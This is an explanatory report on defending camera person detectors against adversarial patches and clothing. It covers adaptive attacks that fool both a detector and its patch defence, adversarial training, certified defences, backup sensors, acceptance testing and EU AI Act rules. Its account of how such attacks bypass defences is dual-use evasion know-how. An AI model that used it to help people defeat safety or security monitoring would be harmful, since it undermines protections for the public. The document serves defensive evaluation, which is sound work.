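L_hide is high while the detector still reports the person, and L_found is high while the defence still recognises the patch. The weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritises hiding the patch from the defence over hiding the person from the detector. If the defence is a neural network whose weights the attacker can access, as with NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO, the attacker can calculate the gradients of both terms and lower them together.

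*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attacked the defences in this way and found that adaptive patches can substantially bypass them. Among the methods that detect or outline patches, only PAD was largely unaffected, while SAC failed easily. LGS was also fairly easy to bypass, because the attacker only has to make the patch smoother.

Jedi was more robust. Lowering a patch's entropy enough to evade Jedi also removes much of the visual variety the patch relies on, so the patch hides people less well. Entropy is therefore a sound basis for a defence, although Jedi's initial protection was modest.

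PAD's result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers could not calculate a gradient through the Segment Anything Model, so in their attack they only constrained the patch to blend in with its surroundings. An attacker who found a better substitute for the gradient, or who queried the defence many times, might defeat it.

Huang and colleagues say that their AdvSerial pattern resists NAPGuard.

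### Why a found patch can serve as an alert

A defence that has located a patch can report it instead of removing it. Ji and colleagues point out that Ad-YOLO can detect attacks in this way. A patch that moves across a yard at walking pace has a person behind it, so a tracker can follow the patch even if the person detector finds no one. The system can then apply its usual rules to the patch's path and raise an intrusion alarm.

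Raising an alert when a patch is found makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose the person detector misses the wearer in 75 per cent of frames and the patch finder misses the patch in 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, both miss in only 7.5 per cent of frames. An adaptive patch can make them fail together, but it has to fool both with the same limited area. An alert also works for clothing that covers most of the body, where removing the pattern might leave nothing to detect.

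Learned patch detectors are best suited to raising alerts, because they can return no box when there is no patch. Methods that process the most unusual part of every picture need an extra test before they can raise an alert. For example, the software could flag a region only if masking it makes the detector report a new person.

### False alerts on thirty cameras

An invented example shows how reliable such an alert has to be. A city checks the pictures from thirty cameras once a second, which gives

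30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000 frames a day.

If a patch finder checks about 2.59 million camera images a day and wrongly reports a patch in 0.01 per cent of them, it produces about 259 false alerts a day, or one every five and a half minutes. The Hamburg trial of behaviour detection had 23 alerts a day, about one-eleventh as many. *Jujutsu* (2021), a defence for image classifiers, has a published false-positive rate of 0.67 per cent. At that rate, the same number of images would produce more than 17,000 false alerts a day.

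Few of these alerts would come from real patches. If two wearers a day each spend 20 seconds in view and the software finds the patch in 90 per cent of frames, they cause 36 correct alerts. Only about one alert in eight would then be genuine, and operators who keep rejecting false alerts may stop looking closely.

False alerts tend to cluster, however. If the software mistakes a shirt for a patch, it will probably do so in every frame until the wearer has left. If each person is in view for 20 seconds, 259 alerts could come from 13 people, and a tracker that grouped alerts by person would cut the operators' work accordingly. Requiring a patch to appear in several consecutive frames before raising an alert would not help, because the shirt looks the same in all of them.

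A poster is a worse source of false alarms because it stays in view. If the software mistakes a concert poster on a wall for a patch, a single camera sends 86,400 alerts a day, or one per second. The operator can exclude the wall from the search, but then the software no longer finds a patch on somebody walking past it. Ignoring only objects that never move is safer, but the software must then distinguish the poster from the person in front of it.

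Existing tests are too small to show that a defence's false-alert rate is low enough for a city. If a defence raised no false alerts on 1,000 independent clean pictures, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or almost 7,800 false alerts a day in this example. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 independent pictures without a false alert, and successive frames of the same street are not independent. NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO left precision on clean pictures unchanged, but that precision measures how well the detector finds people, so a false patch box on a shop window would not lower it.

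### Flagging people for what they wear

False alerts would also fall on some people more than others. A football shirt, a large logo, a floral dress or a traditional printed fabric combines strong colours and sharp edges in a small area, much as a patch does. Training a network on patches that show dogs may help it find them, but it could also make the network more likely to flag anyone with an ordinary dog on their shirt. Neither the NAPGuard paper nor the 2025 evaluation gives separate error rates for people in patterned clothing, so they don't show who would be wrongly flagged most often.

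Even a correct alert shows only that somebody is wearing a certain pattern. They may have bought the shirt as a protest, like the ones Simon Weckert designed, or without knowing that it affects cameras. If police stop people because of such alerts, they are in effect enforcing a dress code in public spaces, and people have no way of knowing which clothes to avoid. Anyone whose everyday clothes resemble the training examples would be stopped repeatedly.

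The objection is weaker for a bus depot at night. Nobody is supposed to be there, so the operator would want an alert about a person in plain clothes too, and few passers-by can trigger a false one. On a busy square, the system could treat a patch as a sign that it may have missed a person, and raise an alarm only if that person also breaks a rule that applies to everyone. The operator would then see a possible missed detection instead of a suspicious person, and the system would not need to record what people were wearing.

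## Training more robust detectors and proving limits

A defence that removes patches from the picture works only if it finds them, because the person detector is still as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the detector itself by training it on pictures that contain adversarial patches. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size, can hide a particular object in a particular picture.

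### Searching for the worst patch during training

The KU Leuven attack keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the patch. Adversarial training adjusts both. For each training picture, an inner search looks for the pattern that causes the largest detection error, and an outer step then changes the weights to reduce that error. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write this as

min_θ E_x [ max_{‖δ ⊙ M‖∞ ≤ β} L( f_θ(x + δ ⊙ M), y ) ].

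Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, x is a picture, y is its true boxes and L is the usual training loss. The pattern δ changes only pixels inside the mask M, and β limits how much each can change. Suppose one set of weights gives an error of 0.1 on clean pictures and 2.0 with the worst patch, while another gives 0.2 and 0.6. Ordinary training selects the first set because it minimizes the error on clean pictures. Adversarial training minimizes the error with the worst patch, so it selects the second set, and the detector loses a little accuracy when nobody wears a patch.

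The inner search takes a lot of computation because the network has to process the picture again at every step. One scheme for image classifiers tries t positions for the patch and then refines the pattern in k steps. For a picture with n people, it would take n × (t + k) runs of the network. With ten people, five positions and ten steps, that would be 150 runs before one weight update.

PBCAT needs only one run per update. It places a patch at random in each box and computes the gradients for the pattern and the weights together, so the pattern develops over many updates instead of starting afresh each time. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, not counting the preparation of the backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the picture. Li and colleagues started from a public backbone that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial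 noise. They found no such backbone for YOLO models, so they did not test any. They believe the method would help YOLO models too, but a city that runs one cannot rely on their figures.

### Clothing unlike the training patches

PBCAT also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by less than 2 per cent of the brightness range. It divides every training patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the detector most.

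Li and colleagues computed new attacks against each protected detector, with full access to its defence. Besides the KU Leuven patch, they tested two patterns that cover a whole outfit, AdvTexture and the camouflage-like AdvCaT, on rendered figures. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, in per cent.

| Protection of Faster R-CNN | No patch | KU Leuven patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
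|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training exceeded 6 per cent against either outfit. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the physical world. PBCAT performs far better, though a detector with 60 per cent average precision still makes many errors.

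Average precision on clean images fell by only 0.8 points for ordinary photographs and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 per cent for rendered figures in normal clothes. Training with noise alone also gave 92.5 per cent on those figures, so the gain probably came from the backbone or the longer training rather than from the patches.

Most of the protection disappears if the detector trains on patches alone. Average precision was then 1.6 per cent against AdvTexture and 0.8 per cent against AdvCaT. Even against the KU Leuven patch it was 35.4 per cent, slightly below that of an unprotected detector. Doubling the size of the training patches lowered average precision against AdvTexture, a clothing attack, from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent. Faint noise can cover the whole body without hiding it, but Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy so much of the person that the detector has little left to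 learn from.

A detector's robustness to one outfit is also a poor predictor of its robustness to another. Trained with PBCAT, the anchor-free detector FCOS scored 55.1 per cent against AdvTexture and 26.0 per cent against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a transformer detector, scored 16.8 per cent against AdvTexture and 56.8 per cent against AdvCaT.

More rounds of training do not close the gap either. In the successive rounds that Bayer and colleagues ran on YOLOv10, both the detectors and the patches improved. The newest patches still reduced average precision more than plain grey sheets did, so the detector had not learned to ignore computed patterns in general.

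The physical evidence for PBCAT is thin. In four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, the trained detector found the wearers in most frames, but Li and colleagues report no detection rate. The patterns' designers supplied the videos, so the clothing was not made to fool the new detector. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests suffice because printing usually weakens a pattern. Digital tests are a reasonable way to judge whether a defence helps, but they do not show how often a street camera would miss someone.

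### A fixed border around the picture

A supplier that cannot retrain its detector can alter the detector's input images. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, surround every image with the same computed border, which covers none of the original image. The border works like a patch placed elsewhere in the scene, but it is meant to restore detection scores rather than lower them.

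To compute the border s, Yu and colleagues minimise

‖ f( F( P(x, t), s ) ) − f(x) ‖.

P puts a patch t on the people in picture x, F adds the border, and f gives the detector's scores and boxes. The expression is small when the detector's output for the patched and framed picture resembles its output for the untouched one. A second optimisation changes the patch to lower the objectness scores despite the border. The two optimisations alternate, and the final border is then used unchanged on all pictures. Computing the border took five hours on one graphics card.

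Yu and colleagues tested the border on the INRIA photographs and on 187 pictures of their own from a security entrance. For YOLOv2, average precision in per cent was:

| Pictures | No patch, no border | No patch, border | Patch, no border | Patch, border | Patch computed against the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 89.6 | 88.9 | 18.8 | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| Security entrance | 97.6 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 51.1 | 45.3 |

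The border adds only about 5 milliseconds per picture, but it also makes people smaller at the detector's input. An 80-pixel border on each side widens the entrance pictures from 640 pixels to 800, so each person is a fifth narrower after the software scales the picture to the detector's fixed input size. This did little harm at an entrance, where people are close to the camera, but it could matter more for a distant pedestrian who is already only 30 pixels tall.

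Li and colleagues later got much worse results with the border. With Faster R-CNN and a patch computed against the border, Yu and colleagues had measured 59.4 per cent on INRIA. Li and colleagues measured 19.3 per cent, less than the 37.3 per cent without any defence, and only 69.1 per cent on pictures without patches. That large loss on clean pictures suggests that the border did not suit their version of the detector, so the comparison may be unfair. There is stronger evidence that the border fails against adversarial clothing. On the rendered figures it barely affected clean accuracy, yet average precision was only 2.2 per cent against AdvTexture and 5.8 per cent against AdvCaT.

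### DetectorGuard proves a box or an alert

All these figures depend on the attacks researchers tried, and a stronger attack could lower them. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) instead proves a result that holds for every possible pattern inside a small area.

Their system runs an ordinary detector beside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each output of this second network depends on a region of 33 by 33 pixels, whereas a YOLO output can depend on the whole picture. A patch p pixels wide can therefore affect at most

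⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

outputs in each direction, where r is the width of the region and s the spacing between regions. For a patch of 32 pixels and a spacing of 8, this gives 8 outputs in each direction, or 64 out of 2,304 in the whole picture.

The network also sets negative scores to zero. Suppose nine outputs on a person score 5 each, for a total of 45, and the system reports an object when the total reaches 20. If a patch can affect four of them, it can at most reduce those four to zero, and the other five still total 25. Without the floor at zero, one output of −100 could cancel all the others.

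The system then compares the two results and raises an alert if the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box. If the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box, because the second network often misses objects even without an attack.

Xiang and Mittal prove that, for a certified object, either the detector draws a box on at least part of it or the system raises an alert. The proof assumes a single patch of known maximum size, but it holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence and chooses any pattern and any permitted position. The alert does not identify the object as a person, but it would often be enough at a closed depot, where an operator can look at the picture.

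False alerts make this impractical for a large network. With YOLOv4 as the detector, the system raised false alerts on 1.6 per cent of clean pictures from COCO. In the example of thirty cameras checked once a second, that rate would produce more than 41,000 a day.

### ObjectSeeker proves that a detection survives

When a person holds a sheet in front of the chest, the software can black out everything above a horizontal line just below the sheet and run the detector on the rest, which shows the hips and legs but no part of the sheet. This view is the same whatever pattern the sheet carries, so if the detector finds a person in it with one pattern, it will do so with every pattern.

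*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a defence. Because the patch's location is unknown, the software divides the image along each of 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines and blacks out each side in turn, producing 120 views. Many still contain the patch, but one clean view with a usable detection is enough.

The software must then merge duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It deletes a box from a view only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60 per cent of it. Suppose the true box around a person has 4,800 pixels and a clean view yields a box of 2,400 pixels on the legs. An attacker might provoke a false box in the full picture to get the good one deleted. But this false box would have to cover more than 1,440 pixels of the legs, or 30 per cent of the person, so a box on the person remains either way. In general,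 the remaining box covers more than

( τ · |b| − |b outside the person| ) / |person|

of the true box, where |b| is the area of the box from the clean view and τ is the limit of 60 per cent.

ObjectSeeker guarantees a box with the right label instead of an alert. In the main tests, the box only has to overlap the object. That is enough for an intrusion alarm, but a tracker may need a box that fits more closely.

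Xiang and colleagues compared both systems using the same detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1 per cent of the picture. Certified recall is the share of all objects for which the proof holds. The columns show results for patches far from the object, near it and on it.

| System and pictures | Ordinary recall | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch nearby | Certified, patch on the object |
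|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, Pascal VOC | 80% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, Pascal VOC | 80% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 60% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 60% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Of every 100 objects in the VOC pictures, ObjectSeeker finds 80 without a patch and is certain to find 18 whatever patch an attacker puts on them. A real patch may still fail to hide many of the other 62. The guaranteed share, called certified recall, is a lower limit on what the detector finds under attack. Testing with a known attack gives an upper limit on what it finds in the worst case. The figures cover all object types in each collection, not only people.

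ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per picture, including once on the full picture. With eight graphics cards and further optimisation, it could process 25 VOC pictures a second. At that rate, one such machine could not quite check thirty cameras once a second.

### Why a certificate offers little against a full outfit

On a person 70 pixels tall, seen from the front in a picture of 640 by 360 pixels, a sheet 40 centimetres square measures about 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.1 per cent of the picture. ObjectSeeker's horizontal lines are 12 pixels apart, so one falls no more than 12 pixels below the sheet's lower edge. If 40 pixels of hips and legs are visible below the sheet, at least 28 of them remain in a clean view, which may be enough for a detection.

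A pattern like AdvSerial would cover about 85 per cent of the same person's body. The head is only about 9 pixels tall, and the nearest line may miss the gap between the hair and the collar. Views from the side might contain a hand. The detector would have to recognise a person from these fragments, and a patterned hat removes the largest.

The outfit is within the published tests' size limit of one per cent of the picture. Here, that is a square of 48 by 48 pixels, which has a larger area than a box 70 pixels tall and 25 wide around the whole person. The proof remains correct, but it certifies a person only if at least one clean view yields a detection. A small sheet has a similar effect when the person is far away. If the person is 30 pixels tall, only two or three lines cross the body, and a clean view may contain only a few pixels of the legs.

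Two people each holding a patch also violate the assumption of a single patch. Xiang and colleagues extended ObjectSeeker to pairs of masks and tested it on 200 VOC pictures with two patches, each half the previous area. Certified recall was 5.1 per cent when the patches were on the object. In 2025, Li and colleagues still described certified methods as slow and limited to very small disturbances.

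A certificate is still useful against one handheld sheet close to the camera. It covers every pattern that fits the area, including those nobody has published yet, and any change that printing, folds or light make to the colours inside it. The 18 per cent for VOC is probably too low for this case, because a patch of 1 per cent can cover most of a small object, while a sheet leaves a person's legs visible. A supplier could run the certification on labelled footage from the camera being used, with patches the size of a real sheet, and report the share of people the certificate covers at each distance.

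The guarantee covers more objects when the patch is elsewhere in the scene, such as on a poster. With the patch far from the object, ObjectSeeker certified 58.9 per cent of the VOC objects, nearly three quarters of those it detected without an attack. This share barely changed when the patch grew to 10 per cent of the image.

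## Protection through several sensors, human checks and testing

A person whose shirt hides them from a detector still moves, gives off heat and takes up space. A camera system can notice them by checking for these signs, even if its detector is as easy to fool as before. Most of these checks also raise false alerts, so a method that suits an empty depot may be useless on a busy square.

### Motion alarms

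The simplest check compares each frame I with a stored picture B of the background. The software updates B slowly so that it follows the daylight, and marks a pixel as moving if the difference exceeds a limit T:

B ← (1 − a) · B + a · I, moving if |I − B| > T.

This calculation does not depend on what a person looks like, so it works against any worn pattern. A loud shirt even makes its wearer easier to find, because it stands out more from the tarmac than a grey coat does. To limit false alarms from leaves and headlights, the system can ignore moving areas that are far too small or large for a person, and those that the detector has labelled as vehicles or animals. However, if a patch made the detector label its wearer as a dog, the system would ignore that person too.

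Motion detection needs little computing power, but it doesn't help on a square where dozens of people are moving. It also stops detecting people who keep still. With a = 0.01 and five frames a second, the difference between the background and someone who has stopped walking halves every 14 seconds, and after a minute only 5 per cent of it is left.

### Paths that end in the open

People normally leave a camera's view at its edge, through a door or behind an obstacle. If a person's tracked path ends in the middle of an empty yard, the detector has probably lost them, and the system can show the clip to an operator. The tracker already has the necessary data, but a technician has to mark the exits for each camera.

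This check works best against patches that hide their wearer only intermittently. Huang and colleagues counted how often the paths of three trackers broke on average in simulated sequences:

| Tracker | Normal clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 3.3 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| ByteTrack | 3.7 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| QDTrack | 3.1 | 12.7 | 7.9 |

DeepSORT's paths broke almost seven times as often with AdvReal as with normal clothing, a difference that a system could easily detect. AdvSerial caused fewer breaks, probably because it hides people for longer at a time. A patch that worked from the first frame to the last would cause none, since the tracker would never start a path. Paths also broke about three times with normal clothing, so an alert for every break would keep operators busy with false alarms.

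### Overlapping cameras

The T-shirt that Xu and colleagues tested lost much of its effect once the camera was 30 degrees to the side. If two cameras view a person from directions more than 60 degrees apart, at most one can be within 30 degrees of the front of the shirt, so a second camera helps against a pattern on one side of the body. The system can raise an alarm if either camera detects someone, or convert both pictures to positions on a ground plan and flag places where only one camera detects someone.

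The city has to pay for the extra cameras and processing. To compare the cameras' views, it also has to measure each camera's position accurately. The comparison fails where the views do not overlap or a pillar blocks one of them, and it is weaker against patterns that cover the whole outfit.

Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras, but one of their tests shows that combining views is not always enough. They attacked Sparse4D-v3, a driving model that uses one network to combine images taken by several cameras at different times. The attack success rate was 36.0 per cent for people without a patch and 65.8 per cent with AdvSerial. The older T-shirt pattern reached 64.6 per cent, although they claim that earlier methods work poorly against this model. T-SEA and AdvReal had almost no effect.

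Huang and colleagues expect more protection from combining evidence outside the detector, over longer periods and from several cameras. This is plausible because one clear view could then be enough to trigger the alarm, but they have not tested such a system.

### A second detector

A city can also run two detectors on the same picture and raise an alarm if either finds a person. In simulated views of people wearing AdvSerial, recall was 63.81 per cent for YOLOv8n and 92.38 per cent for YOLOv12n, so the two models missed 36.19 and 7.62 per cent. The share that both miss is

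P(both miss) = P(YOLOv8n misses) × P(YOLOv12n misses, given that YOLOv8n misses).

If the misses were independent, the last factor would be 7.62 per cent, and both models would miss about 2.8 per cent of views (0.3619 × 0.0762 = 0.0276).

The true figure is probably higher. Both models were trained on the same COCO photographs, so a pattern that fools one in a given view is more likely to fool the other there too. Some views are also difficult for any detector. As an invented example, suppose half the views are easy and half are hard. YOLOv8n misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 62.4 per cent of the hard ones, while YOLOv12n misses 1 and 14.2 per cent. These rates average out to match the published recalls. Even if the misses are independent within each half, both models fail together in 0.1 per cent of the easy views and 8.9 per cent of the hard ones, or 4.5 per cent overall. The upper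 limit is 7.62 per cent, which applies if YOLOv8n also misses everyone that YOLOv12n misses.

A city that runs YOLOv8n would therefore gain about 29 points of recall against this pattern by switching to YOLOv12n. Keeping the old model running alongside the new one would probably add less than 5 more. An attacker who knows both models could also compute a new pattern against the pair, instead of using one made for YOLOv2.

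A detector from another family should share fewer weaknesses, but it may still fail in the same situations. In the filmed distance tests, Faster R-CNN and the transformer D-DETR were more reliable than the YOLO models at close range, but they also got worse at medium and long distances. They also need much more computing power. Huang and colleagues list 180 billion operations for Faster R-CNN and 78 billion for D-DETR, compared with 8.7 billion for YOLOv8n.

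The two detectors' false alerts also add up, except where both make the same mistake. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alerts but make the system easier to evade. In the example above, the system would then find at most 63.81 per cent of the people, no more than YOLOv8n finds alone.

### Thermal cameras and depth sensors

A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of colours, so a print computed for ordinary cameras should not fool it. It also works in the dark. However, the city needs a second device at each site, and thermal images usually have a low resolution, which leaves few pixels for a distant person. On a hot day, the ground may be about as warm as the people on it, so they stand out less. Researchers have also fooled infrared person detectors in digital and physical tests, most recently Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *AdvDyn*. A thermal camera is therefore a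 useful backup against a printed shirt, but not against someone who has prepared for both kinds of camera.

Depth sensors measure the distance to each point in the scene, so a person's shape looks the same whatever is printed on their shirt. A rule such as "something more than a metre tall has entered the yard" needs no neural network, so there is no model for a patch to attack. But such a rule cannot distinguish a person from a delivery trolley, and many depth sensors have a short range or work poorly in rain. If the supplier uses a neural network to interpret the depth image, that network needs its own tests.

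### Human review

Human review works against almost any worn patch if the reviewer sees the right picture. In a system like Berlin's, officers normally see that picture only after an alert.

Operators can check randomly chosen recordings for people the software has missed. If the software misses somebody in 1 per cent of the clips that show people, reviewing 300 such clips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. At 20 seconds per clip, the review takes 100 minutes and gives a rough idea of how often the system fails in ordinary use.

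Random review is unlikely to find the rare person wearing a patch. Thirty cameras record 129,600 clips of 20 seconds every day. If two of these show a patch wearer, an operator who checks 300 at random has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Selecting clips in which another check contradicts the detector is more efficient, for instance where something has moved but the detector has drawn no box. Operators then have to review the false alerts from all these checks.

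### An acceptance test for a city

The city can measure the combined effect of these protections by staging incidents before it accepts the system. It cannot calculate this effect from published recall figures, because nobody knows how often the protections fail together at a particular site. The alarm tests in the Home Office's i-LIDS library, with patterned clothing added, are a good starting point.

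The test should use the city's own cameras at their actual heights and angles, with the compression, frame rate and thresholds planned for operation. The tests by Huang and colleagues at 3 and 5 metres are a useful model but cannot replace this, because a site may have a camera at 8 metres facing the evening sun. The same people should follow the same routes in ordinary clothes, in a plain or randomly coloured garment, and in a computed pattern of the same size. If the system misses 2 of 100 intrusions in ordinary clothes, 5 with random colours and 24 with the computed pattern, the pattern itself accounts for about 19 of the 24 misses.

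Most published patterns have little effect on newer models, so an independent tester should compute a pattern against the exact model the city is buying, as well as using published ones, and keep the new pattern confidential. If the supplier refuses access to the model, the test report should state that the test covers only patterns made for other detectors.

Detection also depends on how people move. YOLOv5's detection rate for people in AdvSerial clothing was 36 per cent when they walked but only 8 per cent when they sneaked. A test limited to normal walking would therefore overstate the protection against someone who sneaks, as a burglar might. The test should also include night, rain and several people at once.

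Each test run should last from the moment the person enters the camera's view until they leave it. The test report should give recall per frame, the longest gap in detection, the time until the alarm and the share of incidents with no alarm. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of incidents requires about 300 independent incidents without a miss. Repetitions of the same walk by the same actor are not independent.

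The supplier must also report false alerts per camera per day, measured over several weeks of normal operation with the same settings as in the staged incidents. Otherwise the supplier could lower the detection threshold for those incidents and raise it afterwards. If the system looks for patches as well as people, the report should show how often it flags ordinary patterned clothing.

The city should repeat the test after every model update. If it has kept the original recordings, much of this takes little work, because the new model can process them automatically. The tester also has to compute and film a new pattern against the new model, because the old one was computed against the old model.

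Such a test covers only evasion attacks, which present a finished model with misleading input such as an adversarial patch. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes these from poisoning attacks, which tamper with a model's training, and privacy attacks, which extract information from the model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) also describes backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses built into a model and activated by a chosen pattern, or trigger. A model can pass every test with computed patches and still have a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger. To reduce this risk, the city needs evidence of where the model's weights and training data came from.

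### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err, a category that fits adversarial patches. The article sets no minimum recall. It also applies to manufacturers based outside the EU that sell their systems there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

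However, the software at Kottbusser Tor may not count as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of the European Commission's draft guidance, lists examples outside the high-risk category for law enforcement. They include software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone. A system that also recognises faces could fall under the separate rules for biometrics.

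By contrast, the camera manufacturer Dallmeier writes in *Video security technology and biometric facial recognition under new EU AI Act* that video analytics without biometrics are usually high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are more specific and a better guide to how authorities may apply the Act, but they are not final. The draft was published for consultation in May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

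Traffic systems are more likely to be covered. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* describes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk, but according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, this is only one of several conditions a system must meet.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a safety function is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and that the provider determines this purpose. A detector that gives slow walkers more time to cross would probably serve a safety function, but the same detector sold only to shorten queues at the lights probably would not, even though a missed pedestrian might be in the same danger. A city should therefore check that the purpose stated in the contract matches its planned use of the system.

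Having an officer check every alert does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not exempt them from the category.

The July amendment also postponed the duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. An existing high-risk police system may therefore have two years beyond 2028, which the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline,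 *AI Act* (2025), gives as the year of full effect.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, regardless of the system's risk category. For a control room, this could include teaching operators that people may be present even when the system detects no one. For a system outside the high-risk category, the city would have to require patch tests in the contract.

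### Why a robust system can still be disproportionate

Civil-rights groups could object that all these measures strengthen surveillance. A detector that a burglar cannot evade is also harder for a protester to evade, and the Service Desk itself warns that police use of AI involves a power imbalance and may lead to surveillance or arrest. Testing cannot answer this objection, because it can only show whether the system finds the people it is meant to find, not whether the police should be looking for them there or keeping the recordings for a month.

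The test result still matters to that decision. Analysing the movements of everyone who crosses the square is hard to justify if the system misses many of the assaults it is supposed to report. But even a system that finds every assault may be disproportionate because of what else it records or where it sends the police.

The safeguards also differ in how much they intrude on people's privacy. Comparing positions across cameras can produce a longer record of everyone's route, while a motion alarm in a locked depot affects almost nobody who is allowed to be there. Thermal and depth images usually reveal less about a person than colour video, but this advantage is lost if the city adds the sensors to cameras that still record faces.
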